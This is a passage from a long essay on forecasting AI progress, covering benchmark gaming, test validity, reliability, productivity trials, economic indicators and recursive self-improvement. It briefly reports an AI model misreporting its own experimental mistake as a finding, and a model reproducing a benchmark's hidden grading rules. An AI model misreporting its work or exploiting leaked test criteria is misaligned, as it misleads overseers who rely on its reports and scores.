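Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes are turned into chess-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

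To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard deviation of about 11 if the margins are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would score two standard deviations too high on average, so a company could gain about 22 points by luck alone. It would gain more if the versions really differed, because it could also choose the one that voters liked best.

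This kind of selection can determine which comes first, but it can't sustain a long upward trend, because ten times as many identical copies would add only about nine more points.

Companies can also choose which model takes which test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the company's Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The paper also describes how OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had secretly funded. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions, and outsiders had no way to check whether it kept the promise.

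### Training for what a program can check

Because reinforcement learning and most benchmarks both rely on automatic checks, developers train models on tasks that resemble the tests, even if they never see the test questions. The models get better at such tasks, but their scores overstate their ability at other tasks. In a small-scale example, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test modelled on the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

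Changing familiar tasks slightly can reveal narrow training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier experiment that altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. The success rate of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made some tasks harder for any programmer, so narrow training may not account for the whole drop. Both models still solved most of the altered tasks, so most of their ability carried over.

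Another result is harder to explain innocently. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. A hidden program checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention these ranges. When the researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro list the task's instructions, its output included all four ranges. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included hidden rules of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

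To check whether such practices distort their capability index, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with ten on which they had not. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test is weak because it includes only 19 benchmarks and no models from 2026. It also can't detect a bias that affects both groups, such as a general shift toward mathematics and programming. Still, it suggests that, up to 2025, tuning models to popular benchmarks moved the overall trend ahead by months rather than years.

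### What benchmarks measure

A score may measure the wrong thing even when the test was kept secret and the score was earned without cheating. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed how each benchmark defined, tested and scored what it was meant to measure.

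About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. On a 100-question test, two equally good models that answer about 70% correctly will typically differ by six points by chance, so many published rankings may reflect only chance differences.

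The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. The American mathematics exam AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it therefore doesn't predict how well the model handles awkward numbers.

The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review shows that designers often hadn't checked whether their benchmarks were valid, not that most benchmarks are invalid. A forecaster therefore has little reason to treat a score on a "reasoning" test as a measure of reasoning in general.

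### A model's best and its dependable performance

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, tests something more demanding, using 136 simple questions and three close variants of each, 544 in total. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. At least three out of four people had to solve each original question, and at least one existing model had to fail every question at least once.

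The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question. They used the results to estimate a model's chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right (four at each of four variants) and its chance of getting all 16 right.

| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
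| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 attempts right on 86% of the questions. If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right on 61% of the questions (0.97^16). The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

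The most relevant column depends on the work. One success in 16 may be enough when answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, because the other 15 attempts only use up computing time. The last column is the better guide when nobody checks the work, as in a company that lets an agent pay its invoices. The columns also show different amounts of progress. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the chance of at least one success stayed at 100%, the single-try score rose by 8 points, and the chance of 16 successes rose from 50% to 74%. Dependability is therefore lower than headline scores suggest, but it is improving quickly.

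The researchers chose questions that a model had gotten wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly without calculators, but nobody tested them on repeats or variants, so the figures don't show that people are more dependable. People and models also find different things hard. Errors in reading images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, while people did best on visual questions.

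### The ARC-AGI record

Forecasters can also read too much into a low score. The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. That year, sceptics cited such scores as evidence that general AI was far off. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on the same test.

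ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

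A low score on a test is poor evidence that models will take a long time to solve it. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a model five units below a test's difficulty scores 0.7%, and a model eight units below scores 0.03%. Both look like complete failure, although the first is three units closer to the test's difficulty. A test can therefore go from apparently impossible to mostly solved while ability rises steadily.

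The rise from 3% in 2025 to 96% doesn't show that models now have general intelligence. Claude Fable 5.2 does well at ARC-AGI-3's games, yet on the purely visual questions in Humanity's First Exam its chance of getting all 16 attempts right is only 62%. Developers also knew from March what kind of test to prepare for, and the scores don't separate the effect of preparation from broader improvement. It is better to treat both scores mainly as evidence about puzzles, since anyone who took 3% as strong evidence that general AI was distant should, to be consistent, take 96% as strong evidence that it is close. The speed of the change does rule out the view that current methods could make no progress on unfamiliar problems.

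### Ceilings and weak elicitation

A test also understates progress when models approach its maximum score. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Lee. The gain was only 3.8 points, but if errors in the questions put the practical maximum at 93.5%, the gap to that maximum shrank from 7.1 points to 3.3, so the newer model made less than half as many avoidable mistakes.

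Faulty tests can also distort scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 of o3's failures on SWE-bench Verified and blamed flaws in the tests for 59.4% of them. Those flaws made scores too low, although memorised repairs also inflated scores on the same benchmark.

Scores also depend on elicitation, which is what testers do to get a model's best performance, such as providing tools, improving the instructions or allowing more time to think. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5's chance of getting all 16 attempts right was 35% at its lowest reasoning setting and 68% at its highest. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points more than with the standard one. More thinking helps more on some questions than others. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of 16 correct attempts from 55% to 98% on mathematical and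 rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

A score from weak elicitation shows only the least a model can do, and readers often can't tell how hard the testers tried. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports on chemistry and biology tests may give too little detail to judge whether the results come close to a model's true abilities. Uneven elicitation can also exaggerate progress. If testers give newer models more time to reason than older ones, part of the measured gain comes from the extra computation.

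### The price of harder tests

A test can measure the limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, METR's task suite had nearly no such tasks left. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

Longer tasks would solve this problem, but METR has to pay people to attempt them. At its minimum rate of $50 an hour, each attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to attempt one. If time horizons keep growing 10-fold a year, the tasks must also become ten times longer each year. A 1,600-hour task would cost at least $80,000 per attempt and take one person almost ten months. At the recent pace, the horizon would grow more than sixfold in that time, so the task could be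 too easy for new models by the time anyone finished it.

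## From test scores to work, discoveries and the economy

Every benchmark leaves out part of people's work, so even a perfect test would settle only half of premise 4. Researchers have also timed people using AI in their own jobs, asked whether colleagues and clients would accept its output, and counted its discoveries. The results vary widely by field. AI has achieved more in mathematics than its test scores could have shown, but it does worse in much ordinary paid work than its scores suggest.

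### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average, and were paid $150 an hour.

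The developers defined each task before the coin flip, which avoids a weakness of earlier field studies. Those studies counted lines of code or changes submitted, and AI can increase both without helping developers get more done. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI.

Even so, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger reductions, of 39% and 38%.

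Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Most of these would matter less to a newcomer or on a small new project. Earlier experiments with self-contained exercises had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%.

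The best models of the time could already fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own. A forecaster who knew only those scores would have expected the models to help, as the experts did.

The gap between belief and measurement also casts doubt on surveys. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gain in the value of their work, perhaps because they had the trial in mind.

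### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
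| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Suppose a developer has one such task and another that takes two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 22 hours to four, but if the developer submits only the second task, the trial will show no effect.

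METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to recover some of the missing effect. AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, and by 25% for the developer who gained most. The pattern supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have shown larger gains, but it can't show how much larger, because the most extreme tasks are not in the data.

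METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up. That is probably right, although the conclusion is based more on interviews and the likely direction of the bias than on the measured times. The first trial is now good evidence only about early 2025. It has been difficult to repeat, which is a sign that developers find the newer tools more useful, but it also showed how badly developers can misjudge the tools' usefulness.

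### Code that passes the tests

An automatic test can check whether a repair works, but not whether the people who run the project would want it. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 repairs written by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 repairs that human programmers had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68% to allow for the reviewers' strictness. A model with 34% of its repairs approved would score 50%.

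After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' approval scores were 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some rejected repairs were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the fault.

For a forecaster, it matters more whether the gap between test scores and approval is growing. Approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. For models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the data hardly show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Approval can also miss progress. Claude Opus 4's repairs were approved hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its rejected repairs worked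 and were rejected only for style.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they got only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the work. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The study therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a success rate on SWE-bench is not the share of real bugs an agent can fix without help.

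### Work that clients pay for

AI is furthest ahead in software. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests it more broadly, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each requiring a finished product such as a report. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and compared the results without knowing which came from AI. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report that the graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as the experts' or better on just under half of the tasks, roughly three times the result for the 2024 generation. Margondai and colleagues put more weight on the trend than on the score itself because the graders often disagreed. They also reject the popular claim that models do such work a hundred times faster and cheaper, since it leaves out the time people spend explaining the task, checking the result and putting it to use.

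The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. GPT-5.5 later reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Some of this gain may come from the supporting software, which the testers upgraded for the three newer models.

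A success rate of 15.8% could be worth almost nothing in practice. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's version takes two, and a failed version is useless. With a success rate of p, the average time is

2 + (1 − p) × 10 hours.

At 15.8%, this comes to an average of 10.4 hours, which is slower than working without AI. The break-even point is 20%. At 50% the average falls to seven hours, and at 90% to three. The score can therefore rise sixfold, from 2.5% to 15.8%, with no economic effect, while gains beyond 20% save a lot of time. A score of 50% may not be far off, because on the logistic curve used for capability indices, the step from 15.8% to 50% is shorter than the step from 2.5% to 15.8%.

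Epoch AI ran a smaller but closer test on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Every piece of work would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who missed the mistake would have drawn a false conclusion from the experiment, even if the work had met most of the other standards.

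In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None met the standard, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's own capability index.

The average understates progress because Epoch AI removed a simple charting task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, AI will always look unready for the remaining ones, even as it takes over more of the work. The share of all tasks that staff have handed over to AI would be a better indicator.

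Researchers also disagree about how to choose the tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for picking fields by their share of the economy, since AI's effects are uneven and much work can't justify the price of the best models. Their own benchmark covers 11 fields where they expect those models to matter most, including chip design and cybersecurity. The right choice depends on what is being forecast. A forecast of economic transformation needs tasks that represent the whole economy, including the parts where AI is weak, but a forecast about AI research can leave out most of those tasks.

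### Proofs that no curve predicted

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which had memorised nearly every known fact, had not made a single discovery. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and a computer checked every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

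Several curves suggested that AI was becoming very good at mathematics. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. But a benchmark consists of problems with known answers, and a score of 98% leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

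Predicting the proof would have required measuring the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis and the model's ability on the same scale, which nobody could do. Time horizons didn't solve this problem, because they are based on how long people take to finish tasks, and no person had ever finished this one. In the month of the proof, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon at 27 hours. Anyone who read that as a limit on what AI could do would have ruled the proof out.

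A horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but a proof that a computer can check needs to succeed only once. Suppose a problem would take one mathematician a 40-year career, or 80,000 hours. If the success rate of a model with a 27-hour horizon fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, the model would solve the problem about once in 700 attempts. This rough estimate extrapolates far beyond any data, and repeated attempts at one problem tend to fail together. But it illustrates how a model with a modest horizon could make a great discovery when attempts are easy to check. Alpöge also guided the early stages of the work, so the proof does not measure what Claude can do alone.

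The proof answers one of the main objections to benchmarks. Nobody could have trained a model on the solution, and the result is exactly what mathematicians wanted, so in mathematics ability carries over from tests to real work. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a proof has a complete standard of success. Epoch AI's research tasks have no such standard, and on them the same generation of models makes mistakes that a careful employee would catch.

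### Counting discoveries

A single spectacular result doesn't show that discovery as a whole has sped up. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) collected public records from several fields and looked for a change in slope around January 2026.

The clearest change was in the number of software security flaws disclosed. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine in 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026, about eight times the earlier rate. For Firefox, the count rose from 210 in all of 2025 to 342 by early August 2026. Some sign of AI involvement appears in 42% of the cURL flaws and 11% of the Firefox flaws disclosed in 2026, so other causes may have contributed. The practical effect is also smaller than the rise in disclosures. In one database, the number of reported flaws grew 45% in six months, while the number that attackers had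 used grew 10%.

METR found some acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. Monthly preprints in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, nearly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this count doesn't measure the papers' quality. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which it found a counterexample. These lists are too short to show a trend. For example, only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved since they were selected in 2000.

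METR found no clear acceleration in seven data series on improvements in algorithms. AI set some of the newest records, such as a 23% cut in the time needed to train a small image-recognition network, but these gains were not unusually large by historical standards. Chess software kept improving by about 50 Elo points a year. METR called the lack of clear acceleration a puzzle, because a research team had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried. Companies may be keeping such discoveries to themselves, or people may have spent far more money on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to improve algorithms.

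One of the seven records, the exponent of matrix multiplication, fell sharply within months. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010, all found by people, had lowered the best known exponent by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25, and in November it published a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The October method lowered the exponent by about 50 times as much as the previous six improvements combined. METR read the record correctly in August, but a flat trend was a poor basis for predicting the autumn's results in a field where advances are rare and large.

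Other signs of faster science are weak. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined preprints up to June and found that papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that mathematical results had not become less prone to error. Output per author had risen, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. AI was the fastest-growing field. Brand's measures could miss a real improvement, since companies keep some discoveries private and better ideas need not come with more theorems. Still, the findings make a broad acceleration of academic science by mid-2026 unlikely.

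### Nordhaus's tests

If AI were about to set off runaway economic growth, some signs should appear in economic statistics beforehand. The economist William Nordhaus (2021) worked out what they would be in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* The central question is how easily machines and software can replace other inputs, above all human labour. Leaving aside general gains in productivity,

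growth of output = s × growth of capital + (1 − s) × growth of labour,

where s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. If capital grows 10% a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows 4% a year when s is 40% and 9% a year when s is 90%. More output can also pay for more investment, so growth can keep accelerating.

Whether s rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch between capital and labour when their relative price changes. If it is above one, firms buy so much more of the cheaper input that its share of total spending rises, so capital's share climbs toward 100% as computers get cheaper. If it is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and labour's share rises. Similarly, if consumers don't spend a larger share of their income on information technology as its price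 falls, growth comes to depend on the parts of the economy that improve slowly, such as nursing and haircuts.

Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether an economic singularity was approaching: productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise, capital should grow faster relative to output, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital and of spending. Most of the tests came out negative, and productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were rising, but at that pace they would take about a century to reach the levels his model required. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

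His data predate today's language models, so the result can't rule out a change since then. The tests also use data for the whole economy, where a fast-growing part doesn't show up while it is small. Something that adds 0.1% to output and doubles every year adds 3.2% after five years. The tests are therefore better at confirming that a transformation has begun than at giving early warning of one.

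### Adoption, profit and productivity in 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures measure only whether a business uses AI, so a business that occasionally drafts an email with it counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around it.

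McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of companies report any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Models improved greatly over that time, so their ability alone doesn't determine whether a company profits from AI. But McKinsey's question, like the Census Bureau's, doesn't measure degree, so a company whose gain from AI rose from 1% of profit to 10% would have answered yes both times.

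In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock-market boom. The contribution is small relative to the investment because most of the money goes on imports. It is also the wrong kind of evidence for premise 4, since construction adds to GDP whether or not the finished data centre is useful. Higher productivity would be better evidence, but Furman calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". On these figures, the American economy doesn't yet pass Nordhaus's test of accelerating productivity.

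AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in part of 2026. Customers are clearly finding more uses for AI. It is less certain that growth is accelerating, because OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As the faster-growing company's share of the total rises, combined growth accelerates even if neither company's growth does. For example, if the slower-growing company starts with ten times the revenue of the other, and they grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, their combined growth rises from 4.1-fold in the first year to 6.4-fold in the third.

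AI revenue can grow fast while productivity figures stay weak, because the revenue started from almost nothing. Much of the economy also consists of work that language models can't do. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

### Whether slow adoption limits everything

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. For example, a hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to connect it to patient records, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model wouldn't shorten these steps much. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended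 ones.

The evidence from 2026 fits this view well. AI has proved famous theorems, yet most US businesses don't use it, and the share of companies where McKinsey found any effect on profit stayed flat as test scores rose. But part of the delay is because the models weren't ready. Epoch AI's staff understand AI as well as almost anyone and were trying to hand over their work, and the models still fell short. The organisation began to automate the charting task soon after a model could do it, so the main obstacle at Epoch AI was the models' ability.

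Slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence of how quickly AI companies will use AI in their own research. AI companies are at least as willing to use it, and they build the models and employ people who know how to use them. They can also adopt a new model before anyone else, without first persuading a regulator or a cautious customer. In OpenAI's public Codex repository, for instance, Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor merged work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

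Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. Much of that research is open-ended, and experiments take time and computing power however quickly AI writes the code. These limits differ from the ones that slow a hospital's adoption of AI, so statistics on business adoption can't measure them. Those statistics are still the right evidence for Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages, because AI can't meet that test until employers far outside the AI industry use it.

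## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies now give much of their research work to their own models. According to premise 5, this speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. For decades, people could argue about this premise only by analogy. In 2026 METR examined a leading developer's records and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, but researchers disagree about how much of the speedup AI caused.

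### When growth feeds on itself

Runaway growth requires each doubling to come sooner than the last, as in the speed explosion Chalmers describes, so a steady exponential is not enough.

A simple model shows when this happens. Let software efficiency be the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let r be the number of times it doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who get through the work twice as fast. Compared with the last doubling, the next one therefore takes

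2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. When r is 1.2, the model fits an endless series of doublings into 4.6 years, so it predicts infinite efficiency by then. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect some kind of friction to turn such growth into an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows at what point growth will slow.

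The model makes several other strong assumptions. It assumes that AI can do every part of the research, and that twice as many AI researchers make twice as much progress, without duplicating each other's work. It also assumes that each improvement goes into use at once, although training a large AI model takes months, and that the AI researchers never wait for chips to run their experiments.

### Estimating r

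Eth and Davidson's case for an explosion is essentially that r could be above 1. We can roughly estimate r from growth rates. When research and its results both grow exponentially, r is the number of times the results double each time research doubles. For computer chips, density doubled about every two years and research effort about every ten, so r was about 5.

AI algorithms improve about 3-fold a year, or 1.6 doublings. The number of researchers is harder to find out. In a pseudonymous LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay guesses that the number working on AI capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. If it grows 1.75-fold, or 0.8 doublings, r is about 2, which is high enough for an explosion.

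This calculation treats research as labour alone, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list a shortage of it among the things that could slow an acceleration. If labour and computing matter equally, and computing for experiments has grown 3.3-fold a year like the world's total, research input has doubled about 1.26 times a year. That lowers r to about 1.25. More importantly, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips now raises research input by a factor of only √2, so each doubling takes

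2^(1/1.25 − 1/2) = 1.23

times as long as the last. The same record of progress therefore predicts an explosion if labour is all that matters and a gradual slowdown if computing matters equally. With computing included and the number of chips fixed, r has to exceed 2. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, 2-fold to 6-fold a year, gives values from 0.8 to just over 2, so only the very top of the range is enough.

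Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If every gain in efficiency let researchers run proportionally more experiments on the same chips, research input would double after all, and with an r of 1.25 each doubling would take 13% less time than the one before. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only in very large training runs, which small experiments can't reproduce. The answer probably lies between the two cases, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

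Companies are also still buying chips. A developer whose computing power grows several-fold a year could accelerate its progress for some time, even if software improvements alone could never sustain an explosion.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues against the claim that they would then improve at an accelerating rate. He points out that rapid growth is common but rarely lasts. A famous 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

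Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down in the same way. Researchers find the easiest ideas first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Physical limits and scarce resources also slow progress, as they have for transistors. A single bottleneck can be enough, because if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process gets only ten times faster.

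Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power for chess and Go programs has grown exponentially, while their Elo ratings have risen at best linearly. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

Thorstad thinks Chalmers offers very little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was small, but the difference in what they designed was large, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's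 contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, divided the problem into two quantities:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of further improvement.

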